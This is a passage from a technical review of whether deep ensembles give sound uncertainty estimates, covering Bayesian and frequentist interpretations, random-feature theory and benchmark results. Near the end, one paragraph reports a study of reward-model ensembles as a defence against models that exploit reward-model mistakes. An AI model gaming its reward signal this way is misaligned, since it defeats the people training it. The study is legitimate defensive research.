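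More familiar uses of empirical Bayes avoid most of this problem by learning only a few quantities, such as the variance of a Gaussian prior, so the data can still substantially change the distribution over the weights. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest that a restricted prior, concentrated near the best-fitting weights but not entirely on them, might give better uncertainty estimates than ordinary ensembles, but they did not build such a method.

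### Three different claims

People who call deep ensembles Bayesian may mean that the members are exact posterior samples, that the ensemble's predictions are close to those of a posterior, or that the ensemble average has the form of a Bayesian average under some data-dependent prior.

For squared error in the infinite-width limit, ensembles do not sample exactly from the posterior of any prior fixed in advance, except in the special cases. Zanger and colleagues' claim that the ensemble distribution "permits no Bayesian posterior interpretation" is right in this sense. If the prior need not be fixed in advance, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues' construction is a counterexample to the claim.

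An ensemble can be close to a posterior without sampling it exactly. How close depends on the network, the reference prior and the quantity compared. The best evidence for a realistic classifier is the comparison with HMC, which used an ensemble of 50 networks, ten times the size that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend.

A distribution can have Bayesian form under a data-dependent prior without having any spread or being close to the posterior. A single network that maximises the likelihood has exactly this form but no spread, and in the comparison with HMC, a single trained network was further from the posterior than any other method.

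## What does the disagreement between members measure?

Ensemble members trained on the same data disagree only because training involves random choices. Researchers have interpreted the disagreement as sensitivity to the initial weights, as the change to expect from a larger network, and as part of the variation that a fresh dataset would cause. Each interpretation has mathematical support, but under different assumptions.

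### The initial function and the kernel

At finite width, members differ both in their initial function f₀ and in their random kernel Θ̂, and so in their correction weights Â(x). Kobayashi and colleagues separated these two sources of variation in linearised networks. Write Ā(x) for the correction weights computed from the average kernel. The trained function is then

f₀(x) + Ā(x)(Y − f₀(X)) + [Â(x) − Ā(x)](Y − f₀(X))

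The first two terms vary between members only because f₀ does, and their variance approaches that of the infinite-width ensemble. The last term comes from the random kernel. One part of its variance depends on the labels and another on the initial values f₀(X). Both parts are inversely proportional to the width n.

In the 60° example, the initial function f₀ contributes 0.648 to the variance. The random kernel adds 0.44y²/n through the label y and, if we treat the kernel and f₀ as independent, about 0.44/n through the initial values.

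Kobayashi and colleagues trained 300 linearised networks on two-dimensional points arranged in a star, with labels of 1 and −1, to see how the two sources of variance behave away from the data. The variance from the initial function grew with distance from the data, while the variance from the kernel depended mostly on the angle between the input and the data. Some of this growth is unrelated to the data, because the outputs of untrained ReLU networks also vary more for inputs with larger norm.

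They then removed each source in turn from ensembles trained in the ordinary way. To remove the variation in f₀, they subtracted each network's initial output. To remove the variation in the kernel, they gave every member the same initial weights, subtracted the shared initial function, and added the output of a different untrained network to each member. For ensembles of five networks, the table gives the chance that an unfamiliar image produces more disagreement than a familiar one (guessing would score 0.5).

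| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | Only f₀ varies | Only the kernel varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.924 |
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.557 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.791 |

Variation in the kernel made detection worse for the digits but better for CIFAR-10, where the ensemble without it disagreed less about house numbers than about familiar photographs. So neither variation in the kernel nor variation in the initial function is generally the better signal of unfamiliarity. In ensembles of eight much larger networks trained with cross-entropy, removing either one changed the scores by at most 0.006, which suggests that the initial function matters less in the kind of networks people use.

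### The gap to a wider network

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied the kernel's randomness on its own. Their networks have n random hidden features that stay fixed, and the last layer's weights start at zero, so every member's initial function is zero. They assume more features than training points, which lets every member fit the labels. With one training point x₁ and label y, a trained member predicts

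y Σᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x₁) / Σᵢ φᵢ(x₁)²,

where φᵢ is the i-th feature. As n grows, the sums approach their expected values and the prediction approaches kernel regression, so infinitely wide members all agree.

Dern and colleagues state that, when the width of each member exceeds the number of training points, the average of infinitely many finite-width members equals the prediction of one infinitely wide model. If so, the variance between members is the expected squared difference between the predictions of a finite-width model and the infinitely wide one. They conclude that disagreement measures how much the prediction would change if the model had more capacity.

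The equality is exact for Gaussian features, but the theorem requires only much weaker conditions, under which the equality can fail. For example, those conditions allow each feature to be one of two equally likely types. The first type equals 1 at both x₁ and x, and the second equals 2 at x₁ and 0 at x. If y = 1, the infinitely wide model predicts 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. A model with two features predicts 1, 0.2 or 0, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its average prediction is 0.35.

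The error shrinks quickly with width. With 100 features of this kind, the average prediction is 0.202 and the standard deviation between members is 0.032. The expected squared gap is the variance plus the square of the 0.002 shift, and the second term is negligible. The capacity interpretation is therefore a good approximation for wide models. This agrees with Dern and colleagues' experiments, in which the average of 10,000 models with ReLU features was indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model.

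### Why Gaussian features would make the variance Bayesian

Earlier analyses of random-feature models usually assumed that each feature is itself a draw from a Gaussian process. Under that assumption, with m training points, Dern and colleagues give the variance at x as

Σ_K(x, x) · YᵀK(X, X)⁻¹Y / (n − m − 1),

where K is the kernel of the features and Σ_K(x, x) is the GP posterior variance under that kernel. Only this factor depends on x, so the ensemble would rank inputs by uncertainty exactly as the posterior does. It would still get the scale wrong, since doubling the labels quadruples the ensemble's variance and leaves the posterior's unchanged.

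Each feature's value at x is the sum of the best linear prediction based on its values at the training inputs and a remainder. The posterior variance comes from this remainder, which has variance Σ_K(x, x). If the feature is Gaussian, the remainder is independent of the training values, so it acts as noise whose variance depends only on x.

For real network features, the remainder is uncorrelated with the training values but not independent of them. The vector ω determines a ReLU feature max(0, ω · x), and the feature's values at enough training inputs can determine ω exactly, in which case the remainder is a fixed function of those values. Features with large training values have more influence on the fit, so the variance depends on how the size of the remainder relates to those values, and this relation changes with x.

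With one training point and a label of 1, one can compare the two cases directly. For large n, the variances are:

| Angle from the training point | Gaussian features | ReLU features |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.63/n | 1.11/n |
| 90° | 0.90/n | 0.80/n |

The GP posterior is more uncertain at 90°, but the members of the ReLU ensemble disagree more at 60°, so even the ranking of inputs can differ once the features are no longer Gaussian. Dern and colleagues found similarly large differences with six training points and 200 ReLU features.

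### Evidence from trained classifiers

The idea that disagreement reflects capacity came from experiments on ordinary networks. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) starts from an identity for the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For any image, the ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions, so disagreement measures how much averaging helps on that image.

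They then tested whether a larger network helps on the same images as an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider network that had about the same overall score, and measured each one's improvement over a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 across CIFAR-10 test images and 0.76 across a newly collected test set.

These figures probably overstate the connection, because both improvements are measured against the same small network. If that network happened to do badly on an image, almost any replacement would improve on it. To account for this, Abe and colleagues made the same comparison between two ensembles and between two single networks, and found similar correlations. The wider network therefore resembles the ensemble about as closely as another ensemble would.

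Abe and colleagues also found that members disagreed more about images from a different source than the training data, but each member was also less certain on its own. Among images with the same average single-network uncertainty, the disagreement was nearly the same for both sources. In their comparison, an exact posterior had higher variance on unfamiliar inputs even after a similar adjustment for average uncertainty, so they advise against treating the members as posterior samples. The adjustment may remove some real information about unfamiliarity, since unfamiliar inputs can also make a single network less certain.

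If an ensemble mostly imitates a larger model, it should have no great advantage over a single model of the same total size. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) finds this for random-feature models with a penalty on the weights. For a fixed total number of features and the best choice of penalty, a single model has the lowest expected error, and ensembles come close as long as each member has more features than there are training points. The analysis assumes Gaussian features, but that is less of a problem here because the result concerns average error, not how variance differs across inputs.

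The capacity interpretation doesn't cover the variance that comes from the initial function. In the kernel regime with ordinary initialisation, the variance between infinitely wide members is still 0.648 in the 60° example. Under the feature-learning scaling, the initial function vanishes as the width grows and the members converge, so the interpretation fits better.

### What a new dataset would change

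In frequentist statistics, the true function is fixed and the dataset is random. The sampling distribution of a prediction is its distribution over repeated draws of the dataset, with the whole training procedure rerun on each. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value for 95% of those datasets. An ensemble trained on one dataset instead shows how predictions vary when only the random choices in training change.

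Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, give the relation between the two kinds of variation. If f̄_M is the average of M members and f̄ is the average of infinitely many, then

Var(f̄_M) = Var(f̄) + (1/M) E[Var(f | D)]

The first term is the variation due to the data. The second is the average variance between members trained on the same dataset D, divided by M. Adding members reduces only the second term.

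Suppose the label in the 60° example has noise of variance 0.25, and the training input is the same in every dataset. A change in the label changes the ensemble's mean by 0.471 times as much, so the label noise contributes 0.471² × 0.25 = 0.055 to the variance of the averaged prediction. With five members, the initialisation contributes another 0.648/5 = 0.130. The total is 0.185, compared with a variance between members of 0.648.

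At the training point, all members make the same prediction, but that prediction has a sampling variance of 0.25 because it equals the noisy label. The spread between members can therefore be larger or smaller than the sampling variance of their average. The spread measures how far a single member is likely to be from the average of infinitely many members trained on the same data.

Sampling variance would also be only part of the error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that bias, the systematic error that remains after averaging over datasets and training runs, does not contribute to the disagreement. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates quickly in one region. The members all smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so they agreed on a wrong prediction. The networks also predicted the variance of the noise in the labels, and this estimate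 was too high because it included the error from the smoothing.

Huang and colleagues remove the randomness of initialisation before constructing confidence intervals. They train one network on the real labels and a second, from the same initial weights, on labels of zero. At infinite width, the first ends at f₀(x) + A(x)(Y − f₀(X)) and the second at f₀(x) − A(x)f₀(X). Subtracting the second from the first leaves A(x)Y, the average prediction of an infinite ensemble. A penalty on the weights changes A(x), but the subtraction still leaves A(x)Y.

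They then repeat this on different parts of the data and use the spread of the results to set the width of the interval. With two parts, the procedure needs four trained networks. In 16 synthetic settings, their 95% intervals contained the true value at a test point in 95% to 99% of 100 repetitions. Intervals from dropout, which switches units off at random to imitate an ensemble, contained it in 86% to 99%. The problem was easy because the test functions were smooth and the labels almost noiseless.

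### Why resampling the data can hurt

The usual way to imitate new datasets is the bootstrap, which draws examples from the existing dataset with replacement until the new one is equally large. Bagging trains each member on its own resampled dataset, which adds some variation from the data. This usually improves accuracy with decision trees but often reduces it with neural networks.

With resampling, each member trains on fewer distinct examples. Neural networks typically benefit from more data, which is why Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every member on the full training set. Random initialisation already makes the members differ, so resampling adds less useful variety than it would for a method without other randomness. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) warns that a bagged ensemble can do worse than a single network trained on all the data.

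*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) reports that, in simulations based on eight regression datasets, the ordinary bootstrap had a higher root-mean-square error than a deep ensemble on all eight, by about 3% to 38%.

Bootstrapping can still improve the uncertainty estimates. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) shows that for a linear model, an ensemble with both random prior functions and bootstrapping can match the posterior exactly with well-chosen settings. Prior functions alone can be inadequate when the signal-to-noise ratio varies between inputs. A practitioner may therefore have to choose between better average predictions and a spread that responds to noise in the labels.

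### Does training randomness stand in for the missing variation?

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that ensembles work despite using a single dataset because training randomness is the larger part of the uncertainty. They measure uncertainty in classification by the mutual information between the label and the weights:

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

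Here H is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. I is zero if every network makes the same prediction, even if that prediction is uncertain.

Jain and Bates prove that as the dataset grows, the ratio of the Bayesian value of I to its bootstrap estimate converges to 1. They assume that some setting of the weights describes the true distribution exactly, that the data can identify this setting, that the model is smooth, and that the number of weights stays fixed as the number of examples grows. They acknowledge that the first two assumptions are doubtful for neural networks.

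They split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to the random seed, which controls the initial weights and the order of the examples. They drew 25 bootstrapped versions of each dataset and trained 25 networks on each version, except for ImageNet, where they used 10 versions and 10 networks per version. The table gives the resampling part and the ordinary ensemble's estimate as fractions of the seed part. Each fraction is the slope of a line fitted across test examples.

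| Task | Resampling part | Ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, reduced to small images | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, 900 training images | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The ordinary ensemble and the seed part also ranked test examples similarly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles capture most of an asymptotically correct estimate of the Bayesian uncertainty.

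The measurements are useful, but the conclusion does not follow from the theorem. The proof assumes that training finds the maximum-likelihood weights so accurately that any remaining randomness is negligible. Under that assumption, the seed part vanishes and the resampling part accounts for the whole estimate. In the experiments, the seed part was always larger than the resampling part, which suggests that the theorem's assumptions do not hold for these networks. This result gives no reason to think that the seed part matches a posterior.

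The bootstrap may also understate the variation due to data, because Jain and Bates usually gave the examples random positive weights in the loss instead of leaving some out. In the kernel regime with squared error, such weights have no effect on a network that fits every label, for the same reason that the order of the examples has none. The resampling part would then be zero even if new noisy labels would change the prediction considerably.

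Their classifiers were trained with cross-entropy, so this argument does not apply to them exactly. Still, switching to the ordinary bootstrap raised the ratio of the resampling part to the seed part from 0.11 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.37 to 0.47 on news topics, though the ratio fell slightly on skin lesions, from 0.66 to 0.61. The seed part remained larger on all three datasets.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

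In the 60° example, the sources of variation respond differently to changes in the problem:

| Source of variation | Variance | If the width doubles | If the label doubles | If the noise variance doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial function | 0.648 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Random kernel, through the label | 0.44y²/n | Halves | Quadruples | Unchanged for a given label |
| New draws of the noisy label | 0.22σ² | Unchanged | Unchanged | Doubles |

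The disagreement in an ordinary ensemble includes the first two sources but not the third. Kobayashi and colleagues' account includes both of these sources, while Dern and colleagues' covers only the second because their models start at zero. The two accounts agree when the initial function is negligible. Inputs rank in the same order under the capacity and Bayesian interpretations if the features are Gaussian, but not necessarily otherwise.

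The frequentist account treats the first two sources as noise in the training procedure, which averaging can remove, and the third as uncertainty that remains however many members the ensemble has. Jain and Bates' results suggest that the first two are often larger in practice, but this depends on the problem. In this example, the third source becomes larger than the first once the noise variance exceeds 2.9, and the disagreement between infinitely wide members does not indicate this.

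## How well do ensemble uncertainty estimates perform in practice?

An ensemble can be useful without sampling a posterior. Its average may predict well even if the spread around that average is a poor measure of uncertainty, and most benchmarks test only the average.

Early results strongly favoured the ensemble method that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had introduced. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks against dropout, variational inference and other methods on data that differed from the training data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They measured accuracy and the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The methods had similarly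 low calibration errors on slightly distorted photographs, but ensembles were the most accurate and had the lowest calibration error on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles also did best on newsgroup posts and, at most levels of shift from the training data, on 37 million records of online adverts.

Variational inference, however, did better than ensembles on rotated and displaced MNIST digits, and dropout overtook ensembles on the advertising data once the researchers had randomised more than 60% of the categorical entries. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the test data moved further from the training data. Larger ensembles did better, up to the 50 members tested, but five members provided most of the gain.

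To test whether ensembles performed better only because they have more weights, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters. These did no better than the original networks under medium or heavy distortion. However, doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the weights, while a ten-member ensemble has ten times as many, so the test doesn't rule out an advantage from size.

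### Why averaging helps

Suppose two ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class. Their log losses, −log p, are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The ensemble averages the two probabilities to get 0.6, so its loss is only 0.511.

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. For a convex function φ and any set of predictions p₁, …, p_M,

φ((1/M) Σₘ pₘ) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ φ(pₘ)

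Log loss, squared error and the Brier score are all convex in the prediction, so on every example the ensemble's loss is at most the average loss of its members. This holds without a prior, a posterior or independence between members. If one made five copies of a network and added random noise to each copy's predictions, the average of the five predictions would still have a loss no higher than the copies' average loss, even though the noise contains no information about where the network is likely to be wrong.

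The guarantee only compares the ensemble with its average member, so the best member may still do better. It also does not cover accuracy, which is not convex. For example, if three members of a two-class ensemble assign the correct class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, two of them are right, but the average is 0.37, so the ensemble is wrong.

Good averaged predictions do not show that the disagreement among an ensemble's members is informative. Two members that give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average as two that both give 0.6, so accuracy, calibration error and log loss are the same for both ensembles when computed from the averaged prediction for one input at a time.

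### Averaging lowers confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities can't be more confident than its members are on average, and it is less confident when their top classes differ. Single networks are typically overconfident on unfamiliar data, so lower confidence usually improves calibration there. If the members are well calibrated, lower confidence makes calibration worse. Suppose they are 80% confident on average and right 80% of the time, while the ensemble is right 84% of the time. The ensemble's average confidence is at most 80%, so it is underconfident by at least four percentage points.

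Both effects appear in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023), which compares methods on six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that arise in practice. One task is to recognise animals in camera-trap photographs from new locations, and another is to estimate wealth in Africa from satellite images. The researchers trained networks both in the ordinary way and with several approximate Bayesian methods, then built an ensemble from each kind. They measured calibration as accuracy minus confidence, so a positive value means underconfidence.

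On the three image classification tasks, every ensemble was more accurate than any single approximation. Ensembling almost always reduced overconfidence, but it tended to cause underconfidence where the single models were already fairly well calibrated. On the camera-trap task, the Laplace approximation was the best calibrated single method, and an ensemble of Laplace approximations was the most underconfident ensemble. On the wealth task, the deep ensemble's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.52 on the harder of two groups of images. The best specialised method reached 0.53, but the uncertainty in these correlations was too large to tell the methods apart.

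### Predicting several labels together

One way to test the disagreement is to score predictions of several labels at once. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins to show how this differs from scoring one label at a time. One coin is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both have a 0.5 chance of heads on a single flip. On two flips, the fair coin gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 0.25, whereas the other coin lands heads twice or tails twice, with probability 0.5 each.

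The distinction matters to someone who wants as many heads as possible in 100 flips and can choose the coin each time. Flipping the fair coin every time gives 50 heads on average. Trying the other coin first, and keeping it only if it lands heads, gives about 75.

An ensemble makes joint predictions by multiplying the probabilities within each member and then averaging over members. If both members give class 1 a probability of 0.6 at each of two inputs, the joint probability that both inputs belong to class 1 is 0.36. If one member gives 0.9 at both inputs and the other gives 0.3, the average at each input is still 0.6, but the joint probability is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. The score for joint predictions therefore depends on the members' disagreement and its pattern across inputs. The earlier comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not test this.

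Osband and colleagues generated classification problems from random networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. They trained each method on 1 to 1,000 examples. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted probabilities from the true ones, for either one label or ten labels together.

| Method | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
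| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint loss is roughly ten times its loss on one label. The deep ensemble's joint loss is hardly lower, even though the researchers tuned its size, trying up to 100 members. Disagreement among the members therefore added almost no useful information about which labels go together. Adding a fixed random function to each member, and optionally bootstrapping the data, closed about five sixths of the gap between the ordinary ensemble and Langevin dynamics. This helped most when there were few training examples.

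Weight decay is one plausible reason for the ordinary ensemble's poor result, because it pulls every member's weights towards zero. In the earlier single-weight example, this kind of penalty brought all the members to the same value. A fixed random function has no trainable weights, so weight decay can't remove it.

The testbed favours Bayesian methods, because the true function is drawn from a known distribution over networks like the ones being trained. But the comparison of joint predictions still held when Osband and colleagues changed the width and nonlinearity of the networks that generated the data.

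### Choosing what to try next

Joint predictions matter for exploration, where an agent has to try actions to learn how good they are. Osband and colleagues tested this with 1,000 possible actions, each a random point in 50 dimensions, and a random neural network that set each action's chance of a reward. Their agents used Thompson sampling, which draws one function from the approximate posterior and takes the action with the highest predicted chance of a reward under that function. An ensemble agent does this by picking a member at random at every step. If the members agree too much, the agent keeps repeating similar actions and may never find a better one.

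An agent's regret is the expected reward it loses by not always taking the best action. Over 50,000 steps, regret was strongly correlated with a method's joint loss on the testbed but not significantly correlated with its loss on single labels. A benchmark that scores one prediction at a time would therefore have been little help in choosing a method for this problem.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) makes the same point theoretically. It proves that a model with a small expected log loss on single labels can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, while a model with a small enough joint log loss leads to nearly optimal decisions.

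They also tested joint predictions on ImageNet with up to 100 independently trained 50-layer networks. Here the ensemble did benefit from disagreement among its members, since adding networks lowered the joint loss more than enlarging a single network did. But adding an epinet to one trained network, whose weights stay fixed, gave a far lower joint loss than the 100-network ensemble, with fewer weights in total than two ensemble members. An epinet is a small network that takes the trained network's last hidden layer and a random vector as inputs, and part of it is a random function that is never trained. Each new random vector gives a new prediction, so the epinet imitates an ensemble of any size.

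*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports a more modest advantage on the synthetic testbed, where the epinet matched large ensembles with a small fraction of the compute. Independent training thus uses a lot of compute to produce useful disagreement, and on small datasets it may not produce much.

### Forecasting El Niño

A study of El Niño forecasts provides better evidence for ordinary ensembles, though for a different use. El Niño and La Niña are the warm and cool phases of a natural cycle in the tropical Pacific. McAfee and Barnes (December 2025) trained 100-member ensembles on climate model simulations. Each network took three months of maps of sea-surface temperature, ocean heat and wind, and gave probabilities for four equally common states of the cycle in each of the next 24 months.

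McAfee and Barnes trained one ensemble on the simulated years 1850 to 1949, another on data up to 2024 and a third on data up to 2098, under a scenario of continued warming. All three made forecasts for simulations held back from training. They had subtracted the average across simulations from the inputs, which removes most of the warming trend. The remaining change was in how much temperature, heat and wind vary, and where.

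The members' forecasts got worse during the twenty-first century, and from about 2040 they also disagreed more. Error and disagreement both rose more in the two ensembles that had not trained on the later climate. Each member's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its predictions and averaged across members, was much less helpful than their disagreement. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, it fell slightly as the errors grew.

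This differs from what Abe and colleagues found for images, where disagreement added little to the uncertainty estimate from a single network. El Niño is hard to predict even in a familiar climate, so a network's entropy is already high and mostly reflects that difficulty. Disagreement is likely to be most useful in problems like this, where even familiar inputs don't allow confident predictions.

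McAfee and Barnes also report that disagreement did not reliably track the size of the members' errors. Under the changed climate, disagreement rose by similar amounts whatever the state of the cycle at the start of the forecast, but errors grew most for forecasts that started in La Niña. They add that disagreement can't reveal a change in how the inputs affect the outcome if the inputs look the same as before.

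Over all forecast lengths together, each ensemble beat every one of its members. But for forecasts up to about three months ahead, the ensembles had worse log losses and Brier scores than their best member, even though they were more accurate. The members were already well calibrated, so averaging made the ensembles underconfident. Part of the problem came from training each network on all 24 months at once. With separate networks for each forecast length, the ensembles no longer scored worse than their best member, but they were still miscalibrated. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out data, largely corrected the miscalibration.

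The study used simulations, so the networks and the test data shared one climate model. It did not compare the disagreement among ensemble members with a posterior, but it tested the disagreement on its own and found that the disagreement rose when the members became less reliable.

### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers, varying the width and the number of training images. They measured disagreement by the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. On MNIST, disagreement fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks with few training images, where they had expected it to be highest.

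This affected the detection of unfamiliar images. With wide networks and plenty of data, street-view house numbers produced more disagreement than CIFAR-10 photographs, as they should. With wide networks and little data, or narrow networks and plenty of data, they produced less, so a detector based on disagreement did worse than guessing. The wide networks were more accurate than the narrow ones, so accuracy did not reveal the problem.

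Fellaji and Pennerath say that theory predicts more uncertainty for models with more weights, because such models can fit the data in more ways. The infinite-width results don't support this prediction, since a Bayesian network's posterior variance approaches a finite limit as the network widens. So it is not an error in itself for ensemble members to disagree less as they get wider. A more serious problem is that their disagreement fails to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images.

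*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a wide network acts like an ensemble internally, because each layer averages over many units. If so, an ensemble of wide networks is like an ensemble of ensembles. If single members have variance v, averages of M members have variance v/M, so larger groups disagree less. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12, and measured the disagreement between the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew, the disagreement shrank and detection of house numbers became slightly worse.

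The worse detection may simply be due to having fewer groups to compare, which makes each variance estimate noisier. By the chi-squared formula given earlier for Gaussian outputs, the standard deviation of an estimated variance is 29% of the true value with 24 groups and 141% with two. The shrinkage alone does not explain the worse detection, because dividing every image's variance by the same number does not change how the images rank.

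Kirsch also repeated the MNIST experiment at several widths. The ensemble members disagreed less as the networks widened, but their disagreement became slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing. The amount of disagreement therefore doesn't determine how well it ranks inputs.

The cause of the shrinkage is still uncertain. Kirsch connects it to NTK theory, arguing that infinitely wide members all converge to the same function. But in the kernel regime, with ordinary initialisation and squared error, infinitely wide members still differ because their initial functions differ. Only the variation in the kernel, which Dern and colleagues studied, shrinks with width in that regime. Under the feature-learning scaling, members do converge to the same function.

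Classification may add another cause, since mutual information is computed from probabilities rather than logits. Logits of 1.39 and 2.61 give probabilities of 0.80 and 0.93. If longer training raises both logits by 4, the probabilities move closer together, to 0.995 and 0.999, although the gap between the logits is unchanged. Wider networks often fit their data in fewer steps at a given learning rate, so part of the effect could be that they are further along when training stops.

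Researchers have tried to restore the disagreement. Kirsch took one wide MNIST network and searched for ten subnetworks that still fitted the training data but used different weights. The subnetworks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks, but they were worse than the original network at detecting unfamiliar images, judged by the entropy of the predictions. Since the search rewarded subnetworks for being different, their disagreement may come more from the search than from the data. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) instead changes the training loss so that disagreement falls with more data and rises with model size, without reducing accuracy or calibration. Given the infinite-width results, making disagreement rise with model size is a questionable goal.

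### Members that share a pretrained model

Most people cannot afford to pretrain a large language model several times, so they usually build an ensemble by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model. These copies have few sources of disagreement beyond the order of the training examples and the random initialisation of a new output layer.

Seligmann and colleagues included two text tasks in their comparison, identifying toxic comments and predicting the star ratings of product reviews. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and tested it on the demographic groups or reviewers for which it did worst. Ensembles were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. Variational inference on only the last layer was the most accurate method but was no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning.

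They suspect that members starting from the same weights end in the same basin. That can't be the whole explanation, because their ensembles of image classifiers also shared pretrained weights and differed only in their last layers, yet they clearly helped. The amount of training was also similar, at 84,000 updates on the toxic comments and 97,000 on the camera-trap photographs. The difference may come from the architecture or the tasks. The result covers only two text datasets and one model that is tiny by current standards. It is a reason to test an ensemble of language models before relying on it, but it doesn't show that such ensembles always fail.

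Building an ensemble from one pretrained model is riskier when another model's training can exploit the members' mistakes. A reward model is a network, usually a fine-tuned language model, that scores another model's answers according to human preferences. Training the other model to raise its score also rewards it for finding answers that the reward model overrates. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models as a defence. The ensembles worked better than single reward models, and worked best when the members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. Even then, some exploits succeeded because all the members made the same mistake.

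Ensemble members can agree closely and still be wrong when their errors are correlated. Suppose each of five members has an error with variance 1, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/5, while the expected variance between members is 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5, these are 0.6 and 0.5, so disagreement is a fair guide to the error. With ρ = 0.9, they are 0.92 and 0.1, so the average is almost as unreliable as a single member, but the members hardly disagree. Adding more members would help very little, because it reduces only the (1 − ρ)/5 term.

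The epinet may offer an alternative to repeated pretraining that takes less computation. In the ImageNet experiments, every draw used the same pretrained network, and the variation came from the fixed random functions. These functions restore disagreement about how to use the pretrained features, but they can't reveal an error that comes from information those features leave out.

### When to rely on an ensemble

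The evidence is strongest for using an ensemble's average prediction. For networks trained from scratch and for fine-tuned image classifiers, about five members usually give most of the improvement in accuracy and calibration under distribution shift. This use doesn't require interpreting the members' disagreement, but it's worth checking whether averaging has made the ensemble underconfident.

Disagreement can also help to monitor a fixed ensemble over time, as in the El Niño study, where it rose when the inputs changed. It is less dependable for flagging individual inputs. The results vary with the dataset, the amount of training data and the width, so it makes sense to test disagreement on examples of the unfamiliar inputs one expects and to compare it with the entropy of a single network's predictions.

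The size of an ensemble's spread is a poor basis for error bars because it also depends on network width and training time. One could rescale the spread using held-out data, but that correction may fail when the data shift. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a similar correction, worked well on ordinary test data but much less well on distorted photographs.

For exploration with little data, the testbed results favour adding random prior functions over training more ordinary members. For fine-tuned language models and reward models, agreement between members that share a pretraining run is weak evidence that they are right.
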